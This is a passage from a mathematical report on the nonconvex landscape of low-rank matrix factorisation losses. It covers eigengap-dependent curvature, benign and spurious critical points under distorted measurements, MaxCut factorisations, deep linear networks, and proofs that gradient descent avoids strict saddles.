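The last value again comes from the swap rule, but it is now positive because Y* keeps the larger eigenvalues. The nonzero curvatures range from 2(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁) to 4λ₁. In the running example, the six curvatures are 12, 10, 8, 4, 2 and 0.

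Close to the optimum, a step of size η multiplies the error in a direction of curvature c by about 1 − ηc. With η = 0.05, the slowest error in the example shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, so each decimal digit takes about 22 steps. If the third eigenvalue were 1.99 instead of 1, the factor would be 0.999 and each digit would take about 2,300 steps. This delay has little effect on the loss, since even completely swapping the second and third eigenvectors raises it by only 0.02, but it matters to anyone who needs the eigenvectors themselves.

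An exact tie is easier than a near-tie because the tilt with zero curvature leads only to other global minimisers, so there is no error to remove. For A = diag(2, 1, 1) the smallest positive curvature is 2, the same as in the running example. Li and colleagues do assume an eigengap, because strong convexity requires a unique minimiser. They suggest, without working out the argument, that a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition could replace it. This condition requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the excess loss, and it gives the same kind of convergence without uniqueness.

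### The five regions

These curvatures hold only at the optimum. Li and colleagues cover the rest of the quotient space by dividing it into five overlapping regions, for any positive definite A with an eigengap. Write κ = √(λ₁/λᵣ) for the ratio between the longest and shortest columns of Y*. Four positive constants fix the borders. Two of them, μ and α, define a radius ρ and a gradient threshold g:

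ρ = μ√λᵣ/κ  and  g = αμλᵣ^(3/2)/(4κ)

The other two, β and γ, are both larger than 1 and limit the size of Y. In the table, Y has "moderate size" if its largest singular value is at most β√λ₁ and ‖YYᵀ‖ is at most γ‖Y*Y*ᵀ‖.

| Region | Points it contains | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | distance from [Y*] at most ρ | curvature at least (2(1 − μ/κ)² − 14μ/3)λᵣ − 2λᵣ₊₁ |
| R₂ | distance above ρ, gradient norm at most g, moderate size | some direction has negative curvature |
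| R₃′ | gradient norm above g, moderate size | gradient norm above g |
| R₃″ | largest singular value above β√λ₁, ‖YYᵀ‖ at most γ‖Y*Y*ᵀ‖ | gradient norm above 2(β³ − β)λ₁^(3/2) |
| R₃‴ | ‖YYᵀ‖ above γ‖Y*Y*ᵀ‖ | slope along Y itself above 2(1 − 1/γ)‖YYᵀ‖² |

In R₁ the lower bound on the curvature tends to 2(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁) as μ goes to zero, so the bound is tight at the optimum. The corresponding upper bound tends to 4λ₁. If μ is small enough for the lower bound to be positive, H is geodesically strongly convex in R₁. Gradient descent with a suitable step size then stays in R₁, and its distance to the optimum shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step.

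R₂ contains the neighbourhoods of the saddles, where one of the two escape directions from the previous section always works. Let m be the squared length of the shortest column after rotation. Tilting that column towards a, the unit vector perpendicular to the columns with the largest aᵀAa, has curvature

2(m − aᵀAa)

and aᵀAa is never below λᵣ₊₁, because r columns cannot fill the space spanned by the top r + 1 eigenvectors. The proof then depends on m:

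- If m is below λᵣ₊₁/2, the curvature is below −λᵣ₊₁.
- If m lies between λᵣ₊₁/2 and a little above λᵣ₊₁, the small gradient forces the shortest column to lie almost entirely outside the span of the top r eigenvectors. This leaves room in that span for a, so aᵀAa is at least nearly λᵣ, and the curvature is at most about −2(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁).
- If m is larger still, the small gradient rules out values well inside the gap, so m is at least about λᵣ. The escape direction is then the line through Y and the nearest copy of Y*, with curvature at most about −0.83λᵣ.

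Every saddle of full rank has at least one eigenvalue no larger than λᵣ₊₁, so no exact saddle has such a large m, and this case becomes empty as α shrinks. The printed theorem takes the minimum of the three bounds, but the proof supports only the bound for the case that applies.

The guarantee for R₃′ is true by definition. The other two gradient bounds also prevent gradient descent with a reasonable step size from diverging. In R₃‴, for example, H rises steeply as Y grows, so each step moves Y back inwards.

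### How small the constants have to be

The constant μ controls the tradeoff between the width of the convex region and the strength of its convexity, and α sets how small the gradient must be before the theorem relies on negative curvature instead. The eigengap limits both μ and α.

For μ, the lower bound in R₁ is positive only if

(1 − μ/κ)² − 7μ/3 > λᵣ₊₁/λᵣ

In the running example this means μ < 0.129, which gives a radius ρ of at most 0.149. The nearest full-rank saddle is 1.73 away, so the theorem guarantees convexity over less than a tenth of that distance.

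The radius is small partly because of the loss itself. If we shorten the second column of Y* from √2e₂ to se₂, the curvature of the loss in the direction that tilts this column towards e₃ is 2(s² − 1), which is negative when s < 1. The point s = 1 is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, from the optimum, so no proof could give a convex ball with a larger radius. In general this limit is √λᵣ − √λᵣ₊₁, which shrinks in proportion to the gap. The radius in the theorem shrinks at the same rate, so only its constant factor could improve.

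The limit on α is more restrictive. Let δ = (λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁)/λᵣ be the relative gap. When δ is small, μ must stay below a bound between 0.23δ and 0.43δ that depends on κ, and α must stay below about 1.5δ. The threshold g is proportional to μα, so a gradient can count as "large" when it is only of order δ². In the running example, μ = 0.12 and α = 0.5 satisfy all the conditions and give g = 0.035. A gradient step lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the squared gradient, so a worst-case step count based on g alone would grow like 1/δ⁴. Near the optimum the actual number grows only like 1/δ, so the theorem is much better evidence about the shape of H than about running time.

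For the graph matrices of spectral clustering with connection radius τ, the gap is of order τ², and Li and colleagues note that μ must be too. They assume that the data lie on a smooth m-dimensional surface and that τ shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/(m+4)). For a million points on a two-dimensional surface, the lower limit on τ is 0.1, up to constants. If τ is near that limit, τ² is about 0.01 and the convex region is very small.

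The same paper remarks that every saddle lies within a distance of order √r·τ from Y*, which appears to be a mistake. Replacing vᵣ with vᵣ₊₁ produces a saddle at distance √(λᵣ + λᵣ₊₁), and both eigenvalues are close to 1 + a with a > 1, so the distance is more than 2. Only the difference in loss is of order τ², so the lowest saddles are almost as good as the optimum but far from it.

### The missing boundary

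The quotient space contains only matrices of full column rank. If some rotation of Y has a zero column, an orthogonal matrix other than the identity leaves Y unchanged, and the space would not be smooth there. For example, when Y is a single column with two entries, counting y and −y as one point folds the plane into a cone with the zero vector at its tip. The distance from [Y] to the nearest rank-deficient point is the smallest singular value of Y. Luo and García Trillos prove that every ball around [Y] with a radius of up to a third of this value is geodesically convex, and that in general the radius cannot exceed the value itself.

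The five-region theorem therefore leaves out the zero matrix and the other critical points with a zero column, but it extends easily to them when A is positive definite. The gradient and curvature of H are continuous in Y over all n-by-r matrices, so the curvature bound for short columns still holds when a column is zero.

Gradient descent that starts at full rank cannot converge to a critical point with an empty column. Each step multiplies Y from the left by I + 2η(A − YYᵀ), and near such a point A − YYᵀ is almost exactly the missing part of A. The step therefore barely changes the components of Y along the eigenvectors in S, and it stretches those along each missing eigenvector by a factor of at least about 1 + 2ηλₙ. Since the r columns span more dimensions than the eigenvectors in S, the r-dimensional volume they enclose grows at every step near the point. Convergence to a matrix of lower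 rank would need this volume to shrink to zero. This holds as long as no single step destroys the rank, which a small enough step size ensures.

It fails if A has eigenvalues equal to zero, as in the exact-rank problem of Luo and García Trillos, where gradient descent can approach the boundary of the space. For example, if A = diag(2, 1, 0) and the starting columns are √2e₁ and e₃, the second column shrinks towards zero and the limit is a saddle outside the space. The landscape is simpler in other respects. With λᵣ₊₁ = 0 the gap is λᵣ itself, so μ can be any number below 0.24 and α any number below 0.82, however close together the positive eigenvalues are. [Y*] is also the only critical point in the quotient space, since every saddle of the exact-rank problem has a zero column.

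General theorems about escaping saddles on curved spaces therefore do not apply directly, because they require the whole run to stay away from the boundary. To obtain a global guarantee, Luo and García Trillos first run ordinary gradient steps from a suitable start until the singular values of Y are within suitable bounds, then switch to a method that adds random perturbations.

The same difficulty is worse for algorithms that work with the product Z = YYᵀ. Using Z removes the rotations, since all rotated copies of Y have the same product. Hou, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Escape of Spurious Critical Points on the Low-rank Matrix Manifold*, study gradient descent on the set of positive semidefinite matrices of rank exactly r, where every step ends by rounding to the nearest matrix of that rank. In their example, the target is diag(2, 1, 0) and the starting matrix is diag(2, 0, 1).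 With step size ½, the last entry halves at every step and the limit is diag(2, 0, 0), which has rank one. An arbitrarily small tilt of the starting matrix is enough to reach the target instead.

These limits are not ordinary strict saddles. When the shrinking eigenvalue of Z is s, turning its eigenvector towards a missing one with eigenvalue λ has curvature 1 − λ/s, which goes to minus infinity as s goes to zero. At s = 0.01 and λ = 1, the curvature of this move is −99 in Z but only 2(s − λ) = −1.98 in Y. The curvatures differ because a short column of Y has little effect on the product, so a small change in Z requires a much larger change in Y.

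Hou and colleagues multiply the speed of the gradient flow by the smallest positive eigenvalue of Z, which cancels the infinite curvature and leaves the path unchanged. For a target with distinct positive eigenvalues, they prove that the flow from a random start converges to a bad limit of rank r − 1 with probability zero. Their method does not cover limits of lower rank, where several eigenvalues vanish together, so they offer a conjecture for that case. They support it with 100 runs on a 100-by-100 problem of rank 5, all of which escaped from the neighbourhood of a rank-3 point. Optimising over all n-by-r matrices Y avoids the infinite curvature, because H is smooth at every Y, including those with empty columns.

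## Changes to the problem that create bad minima or flat saddles

The benign landscape of H depends on four properties. H weights the errors in all entries of YYᵀ equally when comparing it with A, so its critical points consist of eigenvectors. Y can move in any direction, so swaps and fills are always available. The product YYᵀ has only two factors, so filling an empty column changes it at second order. The term that limits the growth of Y does not contain A. If a similar problem lacks any one of these properties, the proof fails at the corresponding step and bad critical points can appear.

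A second-order critical point is a critical point with no direction of negative curvature. In a benign landscape, every such point is a global minimum. A second-order critical point that is not a global minimum is either a spurious local minimum or a flat saddle.

### Seeing the matrix through measurements

Suppose that we do not have the matrix itself, only m numbers, each a known weighted sum of its entries. Write 𝒜(M) for the list of these numbers when the matrix is M, and let M* be the unknown matrix, with rank at most r. The natural loss is

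½‖𝒜(YYᵀ − M*)‖²

The gradient is now zero when 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(YYᵀ − M*)Y = 0, where 𝒜ᵀ is the transpose of 𝒜. Because 𝒜ᵀ𝒜 changes the error YYᵀ − M* before it multiplies Y, the column equation Ayₖ = ‖yₖ‖²yₖ no longer holds and can't be used to list the critical points.

The restricted isometry constant δ measures the distortion. It is the smallest number for which, after a suitable rescaling of 𝒜,

(1 − δ)‖M‖² ≤ ‖𝒜(M)‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖M‖²

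for every matrix M of rank at most 2r. The limit is 2r because the error YYᵀ − M* can have that rank. When we see the whole matrix, δ = 0. For random Gaussian measurements, a number of order nr/δ² is enough.

The proof by Ge, Jin and Zheng, which moves Y along the difference Δ between Y and the nearest copy of Y*, survives a small distortion. With E for the error, the second derivative along Δ at a critical point becomes ‖𝒜(ΔΔᵀ)‖² − 3‖𝒜(E)‖². Since ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² is at most 2‖E‖², this is at most

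2(1 + δ)‖E‖² − 3(1 − δ)‖E‖² = (5δ − 1)‖E‖²

which is negative when δ < 1/5, the threshold in their paper. Zhang (2021), in *Sharp Global Guarantees for Nonconvex Low-Rank Matrix Recovery in the Overparameterized Regime*, raised the threshold to 1/2 and proved that it can go no higher: for every δ of at least 1/2, some problem has a bad second-order critical point.

So when δ < 1/2, every bad critical point is a strict saddle. Speed guarantees need the quantitative version of this property, described earlier. Zhang, Bi and Lavaei (2021), in *General Low-rank Matrix Optimization*, proved it for δ < 1/3 and warned that without it an algorithm may spend exponentially long near points that are almost second-order critical. *Local and Global Linear Convergence of General Low-rank Matrix Recovery Problems* (2021) extended the range to δ < 1/2 for symmetric matrices.

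### A failure at exactly one half

Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues (2018), in *How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?*, give an example with δ = 1/2 that is small enough to work out by hand. The target is M* = diag(1, 0) and Y is a single column (u, w). For a symmetric matrix with diagonal entries p and s and off-diagonal entry q, the three measurements are √2p + s/√2, √6q and √(3/2)s. They determine the matrix completely, so nothing is missing. The squares of the measurements add up to between one and three times ‖M‖², and a ratio of 3 corresponds to δ = 1/2. The loss is

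(u² − 1)² + 4u²w² − w² + w⁴

At the point u = 0, w = 1/√2, the gradient is zero, the loss is ¾, and the curvature is 0 along u and positive along w. The column points along e₂, an eigenvector of M* with eigenvalue 0. Without the distortion, a column in that direction would have to be zero at a critical point.

In 100,000 runs of stochastic gradient descent, each a thousand steps long, about 12% ended near this point instead of the solution. The point is a flat saddle, although Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues call it a spurious local minimum. Along the curve w² = ½ − 2u², the loss is ¾ − 3u⁴, which falls as u moves away from zero. Near the point, u grows at the rate 12u³ under gradient flow, so a run that arrives with u = 0.02 needs about 100 units of time to leave. A thousand steps of size 0.001 cover far less time than that, even with momentum. The 12% of runs that failed were therefore very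 slow to leave the saddle, and longer runs should fail less often.

### Weights and missing entries

Real bad minima appear once the ratio exceeds 3. Li, Zhu and Tang (2016), in *The Non-convex Geometry of Low-rank Matrix Optimization*, work out a case in which the loss gives some entries more weight than others. The target is the 2-by-2 matrix of ones, Y is a single column (x, y), and the squared errors on the diagonal count 1 + a times as much as the others:

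½(1 + a)(x² − 1)² + ½(1 + a)(y² − 1)² + (xy − 1)²

The solution is (1, 1) or its negative. For any a > 0 there is also a critical point (x, −x) with x² = a/(a + 2), and its curvature in the direction (1, 1) is

4(a + 1)(a − 2)/(a + 2)

The curvature changes sign at a = 2, where the ratio of the squared weights is 3. The point is a strict saddle when a is below 2 and a spurious local minimum when a is above 2. At a = 4, for instance, the loss there is 10/3 and the lowest curvature is about 6.7. The heavy diagonal weights fix the sizes of x and y, and the off-diagonal weight is too small to correct a wrong sign. *Global Optimality in Low-rank Matrix Optimization* (2017) notes that the problem can be NP-hard with arbitrary weights, which means mathematicians expect no polynomial-time algorithm to solve every case.

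A missing entry has weight zero. No constant δ below 1 exists in that case, because a matrix that is nonzero only in the missing entries gives no signal. For example, suppose the target is y*y*ᵀ with y* = (1, 0.1, 1), and only the entry in row 1, column 3 and its mirror image are missing. The visible entries determine the matrix, but (1, 0, −1) is a strict local minimum, with a loss of about 0.02 and a curvature of at least 3.7 in every direction. It matches the visible entries to within 0.1 but predicts −1 for the missing entry instead of 1.

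This is the smallest case of a construction by Yalcin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems*. For an n-by-n matrix of rank one, about half of the entries of y can take either sign with almost no increase in the loss, which gives at least 2^(n/2) − 2 bad minima. A simple graph algorithm finds the solution quickly, but gradient methods from a random start end at a bad minimum with probability approaching 1 exponentially fast as n grows. Yalcin and colleagues also show that revealing more entries can turn a problem without bad minima into one with exponentially many. The positive theorems about missing entries avoid such cases by assuming that the visible entries are a random sample and that no small group of rows dominates the matrix.

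Training on a spectral loss can also involve missing entries. If each step draws fresh pairs of data points, the average loss is still H. But if training reuses one fixed sample of pairs, it minimises the loss of a partly observed matrix, and the theorem about H no longer applies.

### Extra columns do not always help

A common remedy for bad minima is to give Y more columns than the rank r* of the target. Zhang's theorem supports this. With r columns the threshold becomes

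δ < 1/(1 + √(r*/r))

where δ now refers to matrices of rank up to r + r*. For r* = 1, it rises from 1/2 with one column to 2/3 with four. In an experiment on a problem with δ = 1/2, stochastic gradient descent failed in 11 of 100 runs with one column and in none with two.

However, δ itself can grow with the rank. McRae and Zhang (2026), in *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO*, construct measurements for which the landscape is benign with r = r* but has a spurious local minimum with more columns. They also observed this with 475 random Gaussian measurements of a 50-by-51 matrix of rank 2. The landscape looked benign with two columns, bad minima appeared with slightly more, and they disappeared as the number of columns increased further.

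All these thresholds are sufficient conditions that practical problems usually violate. Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues put typical values of δ in applications between 0.99 and 0.9999, yet the factored approach often still works. Theorists are therefore looking for weaker conditions. McRae (2026), in *Low-rank matrix recovery landscapes beyond RIP with application to rank-one measurements*, requires the upper bound on ‖𝒜(M)‖² only for matrices M in the tangent space at the target, which are small changes to the target that preserve its rank to first order.

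### Rows of fixed length

The next change keeps the matrix fully observed but constrains Y. A semidefinite program minimises a linear function of a positive semidefinite matrix X under linear constraints. In programs of MaxCut type, the constraints fix every diagonal entry of X at 1 and the function is −⟨C, X⟩ for a given symmetric matrix C. MaxCut is the problem of splitting the vertices of a graph into two groups with as much edge weight as possible between them. If we write X = VVᵀ, where V has p columns, the constraints require every row of V to have length one.

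Let S = D − C, where D is the diagonal matrix with the same diagonal as CVVᵀ. A direction θ is allowed if each row of θ is perpendicular to the same row of V. At a critical point, SV = 0 and the curvature in an allowed direction θ is 2⟨S, θθᵀ⟩. If V has an empty column, any vector can go into that column of θ, so an eigenvector of S with a negative eigenvalue gives an escape direction, just like a fill in H. If V has no empty column, the constraint may forbid every such move, so the earlier proof fails.

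For example, if six vertices form a ring and C is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise, the minimum is −12, with all rows equal. For p = 2, placing the six rows around a circle at steps of 60 degrees gives a spurious local minimum with value −6. Turning the rows by small angles never lowers this value, because the curvature is a sum of squared differences between neighbouring angles. A third column removes the spurious minimum, because all six rows can then tilt out of the plane together, a direction with curvature −2.

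How many columns are enough in general? Rakoto Endor and Waldspurger (2024), in *Benign landscape for Burer-Monteiro factorizations of MaxCut-type semidefinite programs*, answer this when the optimal X is xxᵀ for a vector x of signs. They define the Laplacian L as the diagonal part of Cxxᵀ minus C. If every entry of x is 1 and C contains the weights of a graph, this is the ordinary graph Laplacian. They assume that L is positive semidefinite and that its eigenvalue 0 occurs only once. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue of L divided by the smallest positive one. If

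p > condition number of L

then every second-order critical point is a global minimum. The bound is sharp: for every p ≥ 2 and n ≥ 6p, with n or p even, there is a matrix C whose condition number is exactly p and which has a bad second-order critical point. An earlier bound by Ling required p to be at least twice the condition number plus one.

The eigenvalues of L for the ring are 0, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4, so the theorem requires five columns, although three already remove the bad minimum described above. The condition covers even the worst matrix with a given condition number. For H, by contrast, close eigenvalues slow gradient descent but never create a bad minimum.

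One application is recovering n unknown signs from noisy products of pairs. Above a noise level of about √(n/(2 log n)), researchers expect no algorithm to succeed. Rakoto Endor and Waldspurger prove that with p columns, the landscape is benign up to a fraction (p − 1)/(p + 1) of that level, which is a third for p = 2 and 80% for p = 9. *Benign landscapes for synchronization on spheres via normalized Laplacian matrices* (2025) improves the result by first rescaling L with a diagonal matrix, which can lower the condition number considerably.

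### Three or more factors

Deep linear networks replace the two factors with N matrices and minimise ½‖W_N⋯W₁ − Σ‖² for a target Σ. Near the point where every matrix is zero, moving a distance t changes the product by a multiple of tᴺ. With two factors this change is second-order, so the loss has negative curvature in some direction. With three or more, every second derivative of the loss vanishes at zero, and the fill rule fails because filling one factor has no effect while the others are empty. The zero point is then a flat saddle, an instance of Kawaguchi's result mentioned earlier.

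The delay near this saddle grows quickly with depth. If the N factors are single numbers that all start at 0.01 and the target is 1, each factor w follows dw/dt = wᴺ⁻¹(1 − wᴺ) under gradient flow. Leaving the neighbourhood of zero then takes about 5 units of time with two factors, 100 with three and 5,000 with four.

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization Under Random Initialization*, prove that gradient descent can nevertheless reach the global minimum with four square matrices in polynomial time. Their assumptions are strong:

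- All singular values of the target are equal, so it is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix (or of its complex counterpart, a unitary matrix).
- The loss includes a large penalty on the differences W_jW_jᵀ − W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1}, which keeps neighbouring matrices balanced, meaning similar in size. With complex entries, the conjugate transpose replaces the transpose.
- The starting entries are small independent Gaussian numbers and the step size is small.

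Under these conditions, gradient descent succeeds with high probability from complex starting matrices but with probability only about one half from real ones.

The case of single numbers explains the difference. Suppose that the four factors have equal absolute value, which is what the penalty enforces, and let P be their product. Under gradient flow,

dP/dt = 4|P|^(3/2)(1 − P)

so P moves along the straight line towards 1. If P starts as a negative real number, that line passes through 0. The speed vanishes there, so P slows down and never gets past. If P starts as a complex number, the line misses 0 unless P happens to be real and negative, which has probability zero.

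For matrices, the determinant of the product takes the place of P. We can rotate the problem so that the target has a positive determinant. Under gradient flow with exactly balanced factors, the determinant of a real product cannot change sign, since a singular value would have to pass through zero. Half of real Gaussian starts have a negative determinant, and Luo and colleagues prove that the loss does not converge to zero from them. If the product is complex, its determinant can move around zero in the complex plane.

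The penalty contributes to the failure. Without it, the real start (−½, 1, 1, 1) reaches the target because the first factor can cross zero while the others stay large. The result therefore does not mean that deep networks fail half the time in practice. It also has little bearing on finding leading eigenvectors, since a target with equal singular values has no leading directions.

### A loss with no floor

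The orbital minimisation method, which computational chemists developed in the 1990s, also finds leading eigenvectors. Its loss is

tr((I − VVᵀ)²A)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. At the minimum, VVᵀ is the projection onto the span of the top eigenvectors, so the columns of V have length one instead of √λ, up to rotation. Ryu, Zhou and Wornell (2025), in *Revisiting Orbital Minimization Method for Neural Operator Decomposition*, recall that this loss has no spurious local minima when A is positive semidefinite. Its curvatures resemble those of H. Swapping vⱼ for vᵢ has curvature 2(λⱼ − λᵢ), exactly as before, and filling an empty column with vᵢ has curvature −4λᵢ instead of −2λᵢ.

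The two losses differ once V is large. H contains the term ½‖YᵀY‖², which grows in every direction whatever A is. The corresponding term here is tr(VᵀV·VᵀAV), which contains A and is negative along eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. For A = diag(3, 2, −1) and one column, the intended solution e₁ has a loss of 1, while the loss at ce₃ is

5 − (1 − c²)²

This rises until c = 1 and then falls without limit, reaching −4 at c = 2. The earlier argument fails at the bound on large Y, which kept gradient descent from diverging.

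Ryu, Zhou and Wornell ran into this instability when they trained networks on the hydrogen atom problem, whose eigenvalues start at 1, 1/9 and 1/25 and fall towards zero. They conjecture that minibatch noise made some small eigenvalues look negative, and that minimising the loss then made the network diverge. The operator itself may also contribute, because it is the negative of the atom's energy. Functions that oscillate rapidly can have arbitrarily high kinetic energy, so the operator takes arbitrarily negative values on some functions.

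Two changes made the training stable. One is the upward shift described earlier, which adds κ times the identity, lifting the small eigenvalues away from zero. For a matrix, this is equivalent to adding the penalty κ‖VᵀV − I‖² to the loss. In the hydrogen problem, no finite shift makes the whole operator positive, so the shift's success there must depend on the network avoiding very rapid oscillations.

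The other change replaces the gradient with Sanger's rule, an older update for principal component analysis. For a single column v, the negative gradient is 2(I − vvᵀ)Av + 2A(I − vvᵀ)v, and Sanger's rule keeps only (I − vvᵀ)Av. Sanger's rule is not the gradient of any function. It matched the accuracy of the squared-error loss on the hydrogen atom, which Ryu, Zhou and Wornell found surprising. The rule has no guarantee against divergence, because a column cvⱼ with c > 1 and λⱼ < 0 also grows under it.

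## Why gradient descent almost never stops at a strict saddle

The second claim is that gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle. There are two proofs. One applies to any smooth loss, with finite steps, but does not identify the starts that converge to a saddle. The other applies only to gradient flow on H, but describes those starts exactly.

### The general argument

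One step of gradient descent on a loss f moves the point x to g(x) = x − η∇f(x), so critical points stay where they are. Near a critical point, a step multiplies the displacement from it along a direction of curvature c by about 1 − ηc. Displacements therefore shrink along directions of positive curvature, if η is small enough, and grow along directions of negative curvature.

In the running example, where A = diag(3, 2, 1) and r = 2, the saddle with columns √3e₁ and e₃ has curvatures 12, 8, 4, 2, 0 and −2. With η = 0.05, each step multiplies the displacement along the corresponding directions by 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1.1. Only a point with no displacement in the last direction can approach the saddle. In this linear approximation, such points form a five-dimensional subspace of a six-dimensional space, so they have zero volume, just as a line has zero area in the plane.

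The approximation holds only near the saddle, whereas a random start can be anywhere. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, closed this gap with a theorem from the study of dynamical systems. Their argument has four steps:

1. **Linearise.** The derivative of g at the saddle x* is I − η∇²f(x*), where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives. A strict saddle has a direction of negative curvature, so this matrix has an eigenvalue greater than 1.
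2. **Find the local set.** By the centre-stable manifold theorem, some small ball around x* contains a smooth surface with the following property: any run that stays in the ball for ever lies on the surface. The surface may be curved, but its dimension is the number of directions whose curvature is not negative.
3. **Measure it.** At least one direction is missing, so the surface has zero volume.
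4. **Pull it back.** A run that converges to x* must enter the ball at some step and never leave it again. Its start therefore belongs to the set of points that g carries onto the surface after 0, 1, 2 or more steps. If g has a smooth inverse, each of these sets has zero volume, because a smooth map cannot turn a set of zero volume into one of positive volume. A countable union of such sets also has zero volume.

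A start drawn from any distribution with a density, such as independent Gaussian entries, lands in a set of zero volume with probability zero.

The last step requires g to be invertible, which Lee and colleagues ensure by limiting the step size η. Suppose the gradient has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that ∇f(x) and ∇f(z) never differ by more than L times the distance between x and z. If g sent two different points x and z to the same place, then x − z would equal η(∇f(x) − ∇f(z)), whose length is at most ηL times the length of x − z. This is impossible when η < 1/L.

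Their proof also assumes at most countably many saddles. H violates this assumption because rotating a saddle with at least one nonzero column gives a continuous family of saddles. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2016) removes the assumption. Every saddle has its own ball from step 2, and by Lindelöf's lemma, a standard result in topology, countably many of these balls cover all the saddles. A run that converges to any saddle ends up inside one of these balls, so countably many surfaces are enough. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the argument to other algorithms, including ones that update one block of variables at a time.

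### A quartic loss has no Lipschitz constant

H is a polynomial of degree four, so its curvature grows with Y and no constant L bounds it everywhere. Panageas and Piliouras need the bound only on an open convex region that gradient descent never leaves. They illustrate this with the function x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2, which has a strict saddle at the origin and minima at y = ±1. On the rectangle with |x| < 1 and |y| < 2, the curvature is at most 11, and gradient descent with step size 1/12 maps the rectangle into itself.

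For H, a suitable region is the set of all Y whose singular values are below some number R > √λ₁. To check that gradient descent stays inside, write a step as

Y − 2ηYYᵀY + 2ηAY

If s is a singular value of Y, then s − 2ηs³ is a singular value of Y − 2ηYYᵀY. It increases with s as long as s² < 1/(6η), so it is less than R − 2ηR³ when η ≤ 1/(6R²). Adding 2ηAY raises the largest singular value by less than 2ηλ₁R, so it stays below R because R² > λ₁. Inside the region, the second-derivative formula from the section on critical points gives curvatures of at most 6R² in absolute value, so the condition η < 1/L also becomes η < 1/(6R²). In the running example, η = 0.05 satisfies this for every start whose singular values are below 1.82, which is above the largest singular value at the minimum, √3 ≈ 1.73.

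In *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, Musat and Boumal (2026) drop the Lipschitz assumption and prove that for any twice continuously differentiable loss, gradient descent avoids strict saddles with almost every constant step size, however large. The pull-back only needs g never to send a set of positive volume into a set of zero volume, so g need not have an inverse. This condition holds if the matrix I − η∇²f(x) is invertible at almost every x. For a fixed x, its determinant is a polynomial in η that equals 1 at η = 0, so only finitely many step sizes make it zero. Exchanging the roles of x and η then shows that for almost every η, the points x where the matrix is not invertible have zero volume.

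Gradient descent can stop at a strict saddle for particular step sizes. Musat and Boumal construct a smooth function of two variables that equals (x² − y²)/2 inside the unit circle and (x² + y²)/2 outside the circle of radius 2. With step size η = 1, a single step takes every point outside the larger circle exactly to the saddle at the origin. Any other step size close to 1 avoids this.

For any fixed step size η, the determinant of I − η∇²H(Y) is a polynomial in the entries of Y. At Y = 0 it is a product of factors 1 + 2ηλᵢ, which are all positive because A has no negative eigenvalues. The polynomial is therefore not identically zero and vanishes only on a set of zero volume, so gradient descent on H avoids strict saddles with every constant step size.

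### Step sizes that change during the run

Practical programs often choose the step size at each iteration. The standard method, Armijo backtracking, tries a long step first and shortens it by a fixed factor until the loss falls by at least a set fraction of η‖∇f‖². The chosen step can change abruptly when x changes slightly, so g is discontinuous and the manifold theorem does not apply.

Musat and Boumal modify the search so that, when the gradient norm is below a chosen threshold, it begins with the last accepted step instead of returning to the long one. The step size then cannot increase near a critical point. It also cannot decrease for ever, because the curvature near that point is bounded and every short enough step passes the test. A run that converges therefore eventually uses a constant step size, and the manifold theorem then applies. The earlier steps have only countably many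 possible lengths, so the pull-back still involves only countably many sets of zero volume. This proof does not cover the unmodified rule, and Lee and colleagues warned that a search for the exact best step along the gradient may still get stuck at a saddle.

### Avoiding saddles is not the same as converging

A run that doesn't converge to a saddle might not converge at all. It could go to infinity, or approach a continuous family of saddles and drift along it without a limit. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* raises the second possibility for the two-factor problem, where the saddles form such a family. The manifold argument rules out convergence to any point of the family, but not endless drift along it.

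The usual reply is the Łojasiewicz inequality. Near a critical point with loss f*, it gives constants m > 0 and a < 1 such that

‖∇f‖ ≥ m(f − f*)ᵃ

wherever f is slightly above f*. The inequality holds near every critical point of an analytic function, and polynomials such as H are analytic. Under gradient flow, the speed of the moving point is ‖∇f‖ and the loss falls at the rate ‖∇f‖². The quantity (f − f*)¹⁻ᵃ therefore falls at a rate of at least (1 − a)m times the speed. It cannot fall below zero, so the remaining path has length at most

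(f − f*)¹⁻ᵃ / ((1 − a)m)

A path of finite length converges to a limit. Lee and colleagues use a similar bound on path length for gradient descent with bounded iterates.

The exponent a also determines how fast gradient descent converges to a minimum. If a ≤ ½, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. If a is larger, the error after k steps is at most of order k^(−(1−a)/(2a−1)). For H with an eigengap, a = ½. The spare column from the start of the report has loss ½y⁴ and slope 2y³, so a = ¾ and the bound is k^(−½), which matches the slow decay under gradient flow.

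Together, these results guarantee that gradient descent on H converges to a global minimum from almost every start whose singular values are all below R, if η < 1/(6R²). Under these conditions, the iterates stay bounded and the loss falls at every step, so the run converges to a critical point. For almost every such start, that point is not a strict saddle, and every other critical point of H is a global minimum.

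Musat and Boumal's line search removes the restriction on the starting point. The loss never rises, and ‖YYᵀ‖ is at most ‖A‖ + √(2H(Y)), so the iterates stay bounded from any starting point. They converge to a global minimum from almost every starting point, with any initial step size.

### What goes wrong when steps are too long

With a constant step size, gradient descent can avoid saddles and still fail to reach a minimum. Panageas and Piliouras point out that if the largest curvature at every minimum exceeds some number γ, gradient descent must use a step below 2/γ to converge to one. A longer step overshoots along the direction of largest curvature and lands further from the minimum than it began. At every global minimum of H the largest curvature is 4λ₁, so the limit is 1/(2λ₁), or 1/6 in the running example.

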